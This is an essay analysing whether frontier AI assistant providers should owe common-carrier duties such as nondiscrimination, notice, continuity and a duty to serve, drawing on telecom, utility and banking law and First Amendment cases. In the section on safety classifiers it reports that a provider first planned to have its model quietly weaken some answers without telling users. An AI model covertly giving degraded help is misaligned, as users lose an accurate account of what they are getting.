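# Should Frontier AI Assistants Owe Common-Carrier Duties of Nondiscrimination and Continuity?

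## What common carriers and utilities owe, and how AI assistants are supplied

A common carrier is a business that offers carriage or communication to the public and must serve all comers on reasonable, nondiscriminatory terms. Railroads and telephone companies are the standard examples. Under the U.S. Code's *Extension of lines or discontinuance of service*, a telephone company that wants to stop serving a town must first obtain a certificate from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that doing so will not harm the public. No comparable rule covers AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When OpenAI rolled out GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then the default model for most ChatGPT users, from the app. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) points out that there was no notice period.

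Some writers want the companies behind frontier assistants, the general-purpose products that run on the most capable models, to owe duties like a telephone company's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited the comparison in March 2026 when he told an infrastructure summit that he saw a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water". The remark, reported in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, was about selling AI by the meter. *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), by the legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman, examines the utility framework and notes that writers in *Jacobin* and *Reuters* have suggested it too. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes extending the equal-access rules of railroads and telephones to model providers. *LLMs should be common carriers* (2026), by the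 technology blogger vrypan, argues that customers should be free to use the answers they pay for in any lawful way.

### Where the duties came from

The duties long predate the telephone. England had regulated ferries, carriers, millers and innkeepers "from time immemorial" and capped their charges, according to the summary of *Munn v. Illinois* on Justia, a legal database. A traveller who reached a river or an inn at nightfall had few alternatives. A ferryman or innkeeper who had opened his business to the public could not turn away people who could pay.

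The US Supreme Court applied this thinking to an industrial economy in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Illinois, under pressure from farmers, had capped the prices that Chicago's grain warehouses charged, and the owners argued that the state was taking their property without due process. The Court upheld the cap. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that an owner who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest grants the public some control over that use, and he described common carriers as exercising "a sort of public office". But he wrote that the owner could withdraw the grant by discontinuing the use. *Munn* therefore supports rules about how a business treats its customers while it operates, but not a duty to keep operating.

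States tried to regulate railroad rates on the same basis, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not regulate rates for journeys across state lines. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required reasonable and just charges and forbade railroads to charge one shipper more than another for the same kind of service under similar circumstances. Railroads had to publish their rates and give ten days' public notice before raising them. The Act also created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints.

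The Communications Act of 1934 applied much of this pattern to the telephone and telegraph, and created the FCC. The requirement to get permission before ending service was added separately. Railroads have needed permission to abandon a line since 1920, and Congress added the rule for telephone service only in 1943, as the notes in the U.S. Code record. Continuity is therefore the newest of these duties, and it comes from statute, so the medieval innkeeper is the wrong precedent for an obligation to keep an AI model running.

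### The four duties

The duties of common carriers and utilities probably do not form a single body of law. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, argues that they do not, and separates three issues that courts and legislators tend to treat as one: which businesses are carriers, which rules carriers must follow, and how far the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee lets the state impose those rules. Sitaraman, who is much more sympathetic to the tradition, agrees that utility regulation never followed one model across industries. It is therefore safer to consider each duty separately, since a company can owe one without owing the others.

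The **duty to serve** obliges a business to supply anyone who asks and meets reasonable conditions, and to stop only for approved reasons. A telephone company can disconnect a subscriber for not paying, but not because it dislikes them. The duty can also require the carrier to spend money up front. After a hearing, the FCC may order a telephone company to provide adequate facilities or extend a line. By statute, the FCC must consider public need and whether the expense would impair the company's ability to serve.

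**Nondiscrimination** forbids unreasonable differences in treatment between similarly situated customers or lawful uses. A carrier may charge less at night or give volume discounts if it offers the same terms to others in the same position. The rule differs from civil-rights law, which protects people from unequal treatment on grounds such as race or sex. A railroad that gave one oil refiner a secret rebate and refused it to a competitor broke the carrier rule even without prejudice of that kind.

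The duty to give **notice** is more modest. The 1934 Act, as first passed, required a telephone company to give the FCC and the public thirty days' notice before changing a published charge. Notice alone does not stop the change, but it gives customers time to object, adapt or find another supplier.

**Continuity** is the obligation to keep a service available and to give notice or obtain approval before changing or ending it. For telephone companies the approval takes the form of discontinuance, a regulated process with several steps:

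1. The company applies to the FCC for a certificate. The public must receive notice, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discontinuance, reduction, or impairment of service*.
2. The FCC notifies the Secretary of Defense and the governor of each state concerned, all of whom have a right to a hearing.
3. The FCC decides whether the change would harm the present or future "public convenience and necessity". It may grant the certificate, refuse it, grant it in part or attach conditions.
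4. If the company goes ahead without a certificate, the federal government, an affected state or any party in interest can ask a court to stop it.

The process covers reducing or impairing a service as well as ending it, but there are two exceptions to the full procedure. The FCC can authorise a temporary or emergency interruption on request, and a company needs no certificate to replace or alter its equipment if the change will not impair the adequacy or quality of service. The second exception would matter a great deal for AI, because providers usually present a new model as an improvement on the one it replaces and would presumably claim the exception every time. An engineer can measure the quality of a telephone line, but whether a model's answers have become worse may depend on what the user wanted from them.

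Public utilities, such as electricity companies, owe more duties than most carriers. A utility typically holds an exclusive territory, must connect every household in it, and charges prices that a state commission sets to cover its costs and a return on investment. A carrier may have competitors and no exclusive territory, but it cannot turn away customers for a service it offers to the public.

Payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard are mostly not common carriers. Sitaraman counts banking among the sectors that public-utility principles historically governed, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* lists it among the industries with neutrality or nondiscrimination rules. But payment firms today have only a patchwork of duties. A 2010 US law stops card issuers and networks from restricting a debit payment to a single network. Regulation E, a federal consumer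 rule, requires banks to give customers 21 days' notice before raising fees or tightening limits on their electronic transfers. European Union law entitles residents to a basic payment account. None of these rules requires a card network to accept every lawful merchant or to get a regulator's permission before dropping one.

### How an assistant reaches its user

Unlike a telephone line, which carries what the callers say, an AI assistant composes what it delivers. Several components, most of them invisible to the user, contribute to each answer, and a provider can change the assistant's behaviour through any of them.

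The assistant runs on a foundation model, a trained model that the provider may also sell to other businesses to build on. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the model's weights as learned numerical parameters that encode patterns in the training data and determine how the model generates its output. Developers usually set the weights in two stages. They first train the model on a vast body of text until it can continue almost any passage. In post-training, they adjust the weights using example answers and rewards for answers that people or automated graders prefer, until the model follows instructions and declines certain requests. Much of what users think of as a model's personality comes from post-training, as do many alignment updates, which are meant to make behaviour safer or closer to what the developer intends. Retraining changes the weights, so the result is strictly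 a different model, even if the provider keeps the same name.

Most leading providers keep their models' weights private. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) explains that outside developers can reach such a model only through its API, the interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers for a fee. Some models have open weights, and a customer who has downloaded a copy can keep running it after the developer stops supporting it, so continuity is chiefly a problem with closed models.

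The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, covering what tone to take, which tools it may use and what to avoid. A provider can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model's weights, and the new text applies from the next conversation.

Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them or send them elsewhere. When Anthropic's classifiers flag certain cybersecurity or biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model, the app visibly falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to a June 2026 company statement that Willison reproduced. For requests about building frontier models, the same statement promised a visible fallback in the app and a stated reason for refusal through the API. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic had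 first chosen to weaken its answers to these requests without telling the user.

Routing means sending a request to a different model from the one the customer selected, or choosing a model when the customer hasn't selected a specific one. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, a router picked the underlying model according to the prompt. This spared users a confusing menu but, in Willison's view, made the responses much less predictable. The router featured prominently in the complaints that followed, and Goldman (2025) named it in her headline, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

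AI assistants reach people by two routes. In the consumer app, the provider controls every component, and the user sees a product name and perhaps a short menu of models. Through the API, a business customer chooses a model, writes its own system prompt and builds a product on top. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Harvey, a legal-technology company that uses OpenAI's models among others, as one example. A lawyer who uses Harvey may depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it. When OpenAI changed the endpoints for GPT-3.5 (the addresses to which software sends requests), hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*.

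API customers have one protection that app users generally lack, which is that they can call a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, by name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. The names don't reliably show which is which. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates from its snapshot names with that generation. OpenAI calls its `chat-latest` a snapshot, but it behaves as an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* has four entries between May and August 2026 in which the company released or updated it to follow the current ChatGPT model. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

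Snapshots do not last for ever. Deprecation is the announcement that the provider will withdraw a model, and retirement is the day access ends. For generally available models on the API, OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months between the two, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. (The company is looser with the words elsewhere. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 13 February 2026 as the date of GPT-4o's deprecation in ChatGPT, and means the day it left the app.)

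| Component | In the consumer app | Through the API, with a snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including post-training | The provider can replace them | They stay fixed until retirement |
| System prompt | The provider writes and edits it | The customer writes its own |
| Safety classifiers | The provider can change them | The provider can change them |
| Routing | The provider may choose the model for each request | The customer names the model, but the provider can refuse or divert a flagged request |

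Even a snapshot fixes only part of the service. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word from the model's candidates) can all change while the weights stay fixed, and that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights. The next month it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images and told customers that they might see better results and didn't need to do anything. Few people would want a regulator to approve either change in advance. But a provider can introduce a stricter classifier in the same way, and the service may then refuse requests it used to answer. A continuity rule that protected only "the model" would fix the weights but still allow that change.

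## Whether AI assistant providers fit the legal tests

A company can become a common carrier under US law if a legislature names its industry in a statute, as Congress did with telephone companies, or if a court decides that the company has the features that carriers have historically had. No federal statute names AI assistants, so the argument is mostly about whether their providers have those features.

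Judges tend to look for four features in a common carrier, a list Reid takes from the law professor Christopher Yoo. They ask whether a business is "affected with the public interest", belongs to the transport or communications industry, holds itself out as serving everyone, and has market power. Reid thinks none of these works as a general test. The first, which goes back to *Munn*, is the easiest to dismiss, because nearly any business of some size affects the public interest.

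Sitaraman agrees that the test was never mechanical, and compares it to recognising a family resemblance. In his account, utilities tend to supply an input to many other activities and to sell services, which, unlike goods, customers cannot trade among themselves. Usually something also limits competition. One or a few firms may be able to serve the whole market most efficiently, or the service may become more valuable as more people join it. Customers may be stuck with one supplier because switching is expensive, which Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly. Or rival firms may have to connect with each other, as postal services do across borders.

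Reid and Sitaraman disagree less than they seem to. Reid complains that calling a company a common carrier usually amounts to announcing an intention to regulate it, and most of Sitaraman's features are reasons a legislature might want to regulate a company. On either view, a company's resemblance to a railroad doesn't settle what duties it owes, but the tests are still a good way to find out whether the old reasons for carrier duties apply to AI.

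### Holding out to the public

Almost any adult in a supported country can open a ChatGPT or Claude account by accepting the standard terms, and developers can buy API access at published prices. The providers therefore appear to hold themselves out to everyone. But their terms forbid some uses, and they use safety classifiers to enforce limits on individual requests.

In 2022, judges on two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether social media platforms hold themselves out to the public. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit, in a passage that neither of his colleagues joined, reasoned that they do because they offer the same terms to every user. The Eleventh Circuit concluded that they do not, because they use those terms to make individual decisions about which messages to publish. An AI assistant provider makes individual decisions far more often than a social network does, since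 its model or classifiers can decline any request.

Reid finds a deeper problem, that the test is circular. A company that serves everyone alike holds itself out to the public, so it is a carrier, but the duty not to discriminate adds nothing to what it already does. If it begins to turn some customers away, it no longer holds itself out to everyone, so it is no longer a carrier and the duty disappears.

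The circularity became a problem in the litigation over the FCC's 2015 net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or favouring particular websites and applications. Judge Sri Srinivasan wrote in 2017 that the rules did not apply to a provider that told customers clearly that it was selling a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, objected that companies could then choose whether to comply, and that the rules amounted to a ban on false advertising.

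Every leading assistant would probably be exempt on this ground, because the companies openly sell a filtered product. They would still owe a duty of candour, which is small but has some value. Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5 to weaken some answers without telling the user, which might have breached that duty. Reid also suggests that the FCC could have used its discontinuance power to stop an internet provider from moving from open to filtered access without permission. That argument would apply to an AI company only if it had earlier committed to unfiltered service, and the leading companies have not.

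### Market power

Market power is a better reason for carrier duties. A traveller with only one ferry available needs protection that a traveller with five may not need. Yoo, whom Reid quotes, thinks natural monopoly may be the most coherent justification for common carriage. A natural monopoly exists where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal, and they expected each additional use to cost very little. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $10 a year. A firm with 10 million customers must recover $110 from each in the first year, but a firm with 100 million needs only $20. The larger firm can undercut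 the smaller one and still pay for its next model. Scarce talent, data and computing power add to the larger firm's advantage, as do the savings from building several models in one company.

They expected one firm or a small number to lead, with intense competition among the models behind. They recommended treating the leaders like public utilities, including requirements for reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access. They also saw one possible benefit in concentration, since companies facing less competition might release products less hastily and spend more on safety.

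The premise that each additional customer costs almost nothing to serve has probably weakened since 2023, because an assistant that works on a task for hours uses much more computing than a chatbot that writes one reply. Economies of scale remain, but they are less extreme than in the example.

Narechania and Sitaraman look at the whole supply chain and describe an oligopoly instead. A few firms dominate important parts of chip production, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud computing that the models run on. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm, and that waiting would give the companies time to entrench themselves. They regard open-source models as an imperfect substitute for other competition.

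Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, reach the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technical lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had produced models that outperformed it, according to a later paper by Korinek and Vipra themselves. Abbott and Marar add that new firms can license data, collect it from the web or buy it from brokers, and that independent start-ups had raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They would rely on existing antitrust law to address any abuse.

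Abbott and Marar's evidence on entry is good, but it addresses only part of the argument. Their paper is mostly about data, whereas Vipra and Korinek's case rests mainly on the fixed cost of training. Matching GPT-4 twenty months after its release also doesn't show that an entrant has reached the frontier. Abbott and Marar's own figures for January 2025 give ChatGPT 59.5% of the chatbot market and Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on the same family of models, another 14.3%.

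The market for business customers looks different. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. These three firms alone give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

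A high score does not show that the leader is safe, however. Willison (2024) quoted Menlo's earlier estimates, and the Menlo Ventures (2025) mid-year report added another set:

| Period | What Menlo estimated | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Share of the enterprise market | 50% | 12% | – |
| 2024 | Share of the enterprise market | 34% | 24% | – |
| Mid-2025 | Share of use in working products | 25% | 32% | 20% |
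| 2025 | Share of API spending | 27% | 40% | 21% |

The measures in the table differ, so small changes mean little, but OpenAI's share halved in under two years, which does not happen to water companies. Other investors' figures differ on who leads. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* still gave OpenAI about 56% of enterprise spending, though it too found Anthropic and Google gaining. A more recent figure, from The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, suggests a wide gap between those two companies and other start-ups. It covers only start-ups' revenue, so it excludes Google and does not measure the pair's share of the whole market.

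How hard it is for customers to switch suppliers matters more for the duties than market-share rankings do. A customer who can't leave a supplier is in the ferry passenger's position even if the market has three strong firms. The evidence on switching is mixed. Menlo's 2024 survey found that some businesses left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the best available. Firms' most common reasons for changing models were security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). But OpenAI's change to its GPT-3.5 endpoints showed how burdensome a migration can be. A company that sends a model short, simple requests can probably replace it in days, while one that has tuned its prompts and tests to a particular model has more work to do. There is much less evidence about consumers, whose saved conversations and settings may not move with them.

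Customers can also switch to open-weight models. The best of these trail the best closed models by some months, which is tolerable for many tasks. In mid-2025, however, Menlo estimated that Meta's open-weight Llama models accounted for only 9% of business use and those of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for 1%. Open-weight models may still restrain prices, because customers can threaten to use them.

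High fixed costs did not make the telephone business a permanent monopoly either. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile each built an expensive wireless network and compete with one another, as Lawrence points out in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, an essay he wrote for a 2024 symposium while he was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. All three companies remain common carriers for ordinary voice calls, so competition doesn't cancel carrier duties. Conversely, Reid notes that airlines and pharmacies can be oligopolies without being carriers.

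The figures are consistent with an oligopoly whose members still take customers from one another. This supports protecting customers from sudden changes more strongly than it supports setting prices as a state commission does for electricity. Switching providers takes money and effort, so sudden changes can harm customers even in a competitive market.

### An input to other activities

Assistants fit the first item in Sitaraman's list well. People use them for legal research, programming and homework, and other businesses build products on the underlying models. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* refers to "countless" start-ups that depend on foundation models, and bases its neutrality proposal on that dependence.

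Lawrence warns that large model developers could use app stores or licence terms to restrict applications, much as the Bell System restricted telephone equipment. Bell, the group of companies through which AT&T controlled more than 85% of US local telephone service, forbade customers to attach other firms' equipment to its lines, and so controlled the market for telephones as well. The FCC began to loosen that rule, most prominently in its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, and the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. The answering machine, the fax machine and the computer modem followed. Lawrence suggests that standard interfaces might help even if few companies make the models.

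Depending on AI is different from depending on one AI company. A household needs electricity and usually has one set of wires, so it also depends on the company that owns them. But a law firm may need a capable model without needing Claude in particular. The essential-input argument therefore supports industry-wide rules, such as equal access for competing applications, better than it supports requiring each provider to keep every model running. The argument for that requirement is stronger when a customer's product works well with only one model.

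Whether an assistant is a service or a good depends on how the customer gets it. A closed model accessed through an API is a service. A downloaded open-weight model is closer to a good, since the customer can keep it and, if the licence allows, pass it on.

### Carrying messages and composing them

AI assistants fit the legal tests least well when judged as communications companies. Lawrence calls telephone networks "merely passive pipes", which a model is not. A telephone company delivers a caller's words unchanged, but an assistant asked for a poem has to write it before there is anything to deliver.

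Some uses look more like carriage, such as asking an assistant to translate a letter or tidy up an email before sending it. Even then, the user is paying to have the text changed, while a carrier's customers want what they send to arrive unchanged.

Federal communications law draws much the same line. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines telecommunications as transmitting information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An information service offers a capability for, among other things, generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information via telecommunications. The FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services.

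For two decades, the FCC repeatedly changed how it classified broadband. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit set aside the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules in *In re MCP No. 185*. The court held that broadband companies offer an information service because they give customers, at least, the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere. It interpreted the statute itself because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law.

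An AI assistant is very probably an information service, so the FCC could not apply the telephone rules on discrimination or discontinuance to it without a new statute. The Sixth Circuit classified broadband as an information service even though broadband companies move packets of data between points without altering their content. The case for classifying an assistant this way is stronger, because it generates and transforms information and reaches the user over someone else's broadband connection.

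The classification limits the FCC but not Congress. State law may offer another route. In 2022 an Ohio trial court, relying mainly on the holding-out test, let the state pursue a claim that Google Search is a common carrier under Ohio law, but it did not uphold the claim. Public-utility regulation has never been limited to businesses that carry messages. It has covered the grain warehouses in *Munn* and electricity companies. Reid adds that the common-carrier category has been applied inconsistently even within communications, since the Supreme Court refused to treat broadcasters and cable companies as common carriers and Congress later wrote that refusal into statute.

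The difference between carrying speech and writing it still matters in practice because it affects who gets blamed. People rarely blame a telephone company for what a caller says, because the company did not choose the words, but they do blame AI companies for what their models write. A widow has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She disputes the company's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A law that made a provider answer every lawful request and also left it liable for the answers would put it in a position that telephone companies have not been in.

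### First Amendment limits

A new statute could avoid the definition of an information service, but it would still be subject to the First Amendment. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies removed or demoted users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A state may not override those choices merely because it would prefer a different balance of views.

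In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that companies make protected choices when they select training data, set alignment objectives and design guardrails. If he is right, nearly every alignment update is an editorial act. Similarly, the Cato Institute (2026) reads *Hurley*, a 1995 parade case that Kagan relied on, to mean that a speaker can keep its rights even if it lacks one particular message or combines many voices, as AI tools do.

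*Moody* leaves it unclear whether an AI assistant's answers count as its developer's expression. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the company's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a company hands moderation to an AI tool. No one at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, but developers do decide how readily a model disagrees with people or declines to help. A model's general policies therefore seem more closely tied to the developer than any single sentence it produces.

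The digital-rights group EFF stresses that chatbot output involves the user's right to receive information as well as the choices of the people who made the system. That right limits what the government can do, so it could help defeat a law that bans a chatbot from criticising officials, but it does not entitle anyone to an account with OpenAI.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the first court to directly face whether a chatbot's words are protected speech left the question open. The company behind Character.AI compared its chatbots with characters in video games. In 2025 the judge allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that stage to hold that the words were protected speech. The headline of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* goes further than that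 ruling. The case then settled without a definitive answer, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* Lyons thinks the First Amendment protects many chatbot outputs.

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the most direct challenge to rules about how a model behaves. In April 2026 it sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which is a civil-rights rule rather than a common-carrier rule. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts. It asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado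 AI Act* reports that the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side.

The case has not yet produced a ruling on that argument. On 27 April, a judge paused enforcement until after a decision on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The judge had not decided whether the law was constitutional, though some coverage, including NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026), presented the pause as a block on the law. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute on 14 May, and the new version applies from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation was still going in October.

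Two other xAI cases have gone against the company so far, though neither is much of a guide. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused an injunction on 4 September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day. In California, it challenged a law requiring developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The trial court also refused an injunction, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. That appeal may matter more for carrier duties, because a requirement to give notice of model changes would also compel a company to disclose something about how it makes its product.

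It helps to separate rules about access and price from rules about what a model says. At a September 2026 briefing held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC argued that some of the things developers do to build a chatbot are expressive and many are not, and that it is hard to tell them apart. Some of the duties in question would affect expressive activity more than others. The ratings below are estimates because no court has ruled on any of these duties for an AI assistant.

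| Possible rule | What it controls | Likely First Amendment difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Charge similar business customers similar prices | The terms of sale | Low |
| Close accounts only for stated reasons | Access | Fairly low, but higher if the reason is the customer's views |
| Give notice before changing a model | Disclosure | Moderate |
| Keep an old model available | Access, and indirectly what the provider publishes | Unclear |
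| Answer every lawful request | What the model says | High |

Even the rules in the top row could face First Amendment challenges. Barthold, who by the time of the briefing worked for NetChoice, the trade association that brought *Moody*, gave the example of a special tax on a newspaper's ink and paper, which can violate the First Amendment even though it regulates a purchase. A price rule aimed only at AI companies whose models a governor disliked would face the same objection. A general rule against charging one developer more than its rival would be much easier to defend, because the provider could comply without changing any of its model's answers. Reid also notes that the Supreme Court has upheld several carriage-like rules for broadcasting and cable, even though those industries are not common carriers.

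An obligation to keep an old model available is harder to classify. Customers would see it as a rule about access, since the provider would only have to keep selling what it already sold. The provider could reply that the state was making it distribute answers it had decided to correct. That reply would be weaker if the law let the provider offer the corrected model alongside the old one and label each clearly, and much stronger if the law stopped it from releasing the correction at all.

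## Who may be refused or cut off

The duty to serve is mostly a rule about who can use an assistant, which makes it easier to reconcile with the First Amendment than a rule about what the assistant says. For telephone companies, the duty comes from one sentence of the U.S. Code, which requires a common carrier to furnish service "upon reasonable request therefor". Most of the difficulty is in deciding which requests are reasonable.

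### How a carrier refuses or disconnects a customer

A reasonable request has to be for something the carrier sells. Carriers traditionally published a tariff, a list of services with their prices and conditions. A customer who asked for a listed service and accepted the conditions was entitled to it. In a 1996 case about Mailgrams, messages sent by wire and then delivered by post, the FCC told both sides to identify exactly what the customer had requested under the tariff and why the company had refused it. A customer who wants something the carrier has never offered has a much weaker claim.

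The carrier may attach conditions to service. A telephone or electricity company can refuse to connect unsafe wiring, and it can ask a new customer with poor credit for a deposit, which state rules often limit to a couple of months' bills.

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 required state regulators to consider adopting a standard for how electricity companies disconnect customers. Under the standard, a utility must give customers reasonable notice, tell them their rights, and let them dispute the reasons before cutting them off. It also may not disconnect people who can't pay at times when losing power would be especially dangerous to their health. A customer who is still unhappy can usually complain to the state commission, or to the FCC for an interstate telephone service.

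In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before it cut them off. The Craft family had moved into a house with two sets of meters, received two sets of bills, and lost service five times while trying to resolve the problem. But the ruling relied on the constitutional right to due process, which binds public bodies, and four years earlier the Court had refused to apply that right to a privately owned electricity company. An AI company would therefore owe its users notice and a hearing only if a statute or a contract required them.

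AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether a customer is breaking the law, while carriers can sometimes rely on a law-enforcement agency's judgment. Under a federal gambling statute, a telephone company must cut off a line once a law-enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the line carries illegal betting information. The company must first give the subscriber reasonable notice, and the subscriber can ask a court to keep or restore the service.

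### Banks and the right to an account

US banks have much more freedom than telephone companies to cut off customers. A typical account agreement lets the bank close the account at any time, often without giving a reason. Sometimes the bank can't explain, because federal law forbids it to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity. AI companies also have a reason to withhold explanations, since a user who learns exactly what triggered a suspension may learn how to avoid the next one.

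Regulators have come close to imposing something like a carrier's duty on banks. In January 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, completed a rule that would have required the largest banks to justify refusals with impartial, risk-based standards. The incoming Biden administration put the rule on hold, according to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025).

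On 7 August 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against "debanking", *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025). Debanking means refusing or closing accounts because of customers' political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that a bank disfavours for political reasons. The order calls for banks to base decisions on individual, objective assessments of risk. It also directs regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank. Nelson and Moran (2025) add in *Executive Order Briefing* that agencies had to seek reinstatement for affected clients and develop a wider strategy within 180 days.

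Sidley's *President Trump Signs “Fair Banking” Executive Order* (2025) notes that federal regulators had begun removing reputation risk from bank supervision before the order. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule to formalize that change. In December, the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms and digital assets.

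None of this gives an American a right to a bank account. The order instructs regulators, and a customer can't sue a bank under it. Its test also depends partly on motive, which is hard to prove because a bank can usually point to some commercial or legal risk. An AI rule that banned only politically motivated suspensions would probably be hard to enforce for the same reason.

The European right to a basic payment account, which comes from the Payment Accounts Directive of 2014, is a better model. It extends even to legal residents with no fixed address. A bank has ten business days after a complete application to open the account or refuse, and must refuse if opening it would break money-laundering rules. The directive also limits the reasons for closing one:

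- The customer deliberately used the account for illegal purposes.
- The customer gave false information to get it.
- Nobody used it for more than 24 months.
- The customer no longer lives legally in the EU.
- The customer has opened a second account that meets the same needs in the same country.

The bank can act at once in the first two cases but must give two months' notice in the others. It must also tell the customer how to complain. A similar rule for AI could guarantee a basic assistant account without requiring the provider to offer every model or answer every question.

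The case for such a guarantee is weaker than it is for banking. Someone without a bank account may struggle to receive wages or pay rent, while someone OpenAI has suspended can open an account with Google or Anthropic the same day. The case would be stronger if providers shared lists of banned users, or if employers and public services required a particular assistant.

### What AI companies' terms allow

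Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use another company's product built on Claude. Someone can therefore break Anthropic's rules without having an account with Anthropic. If Anthropic responds by cutting off the company that built the product, that company's other customers lose the service too. A duty to serve would have to protect those customers, perhaps by giving the company time to remove the offending user first.

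Location is the simplest ground for refusal. Anthropic limits access to a list of supported countries and regions. Utilities also serve limited territories, but Anthropic went further in September 2025 by announcing that it would exclude companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might therefore be refused service that a neighboring business can get. National security may justify that distinction, but a carrier would normally expect a government to make it, through sanctions or an order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

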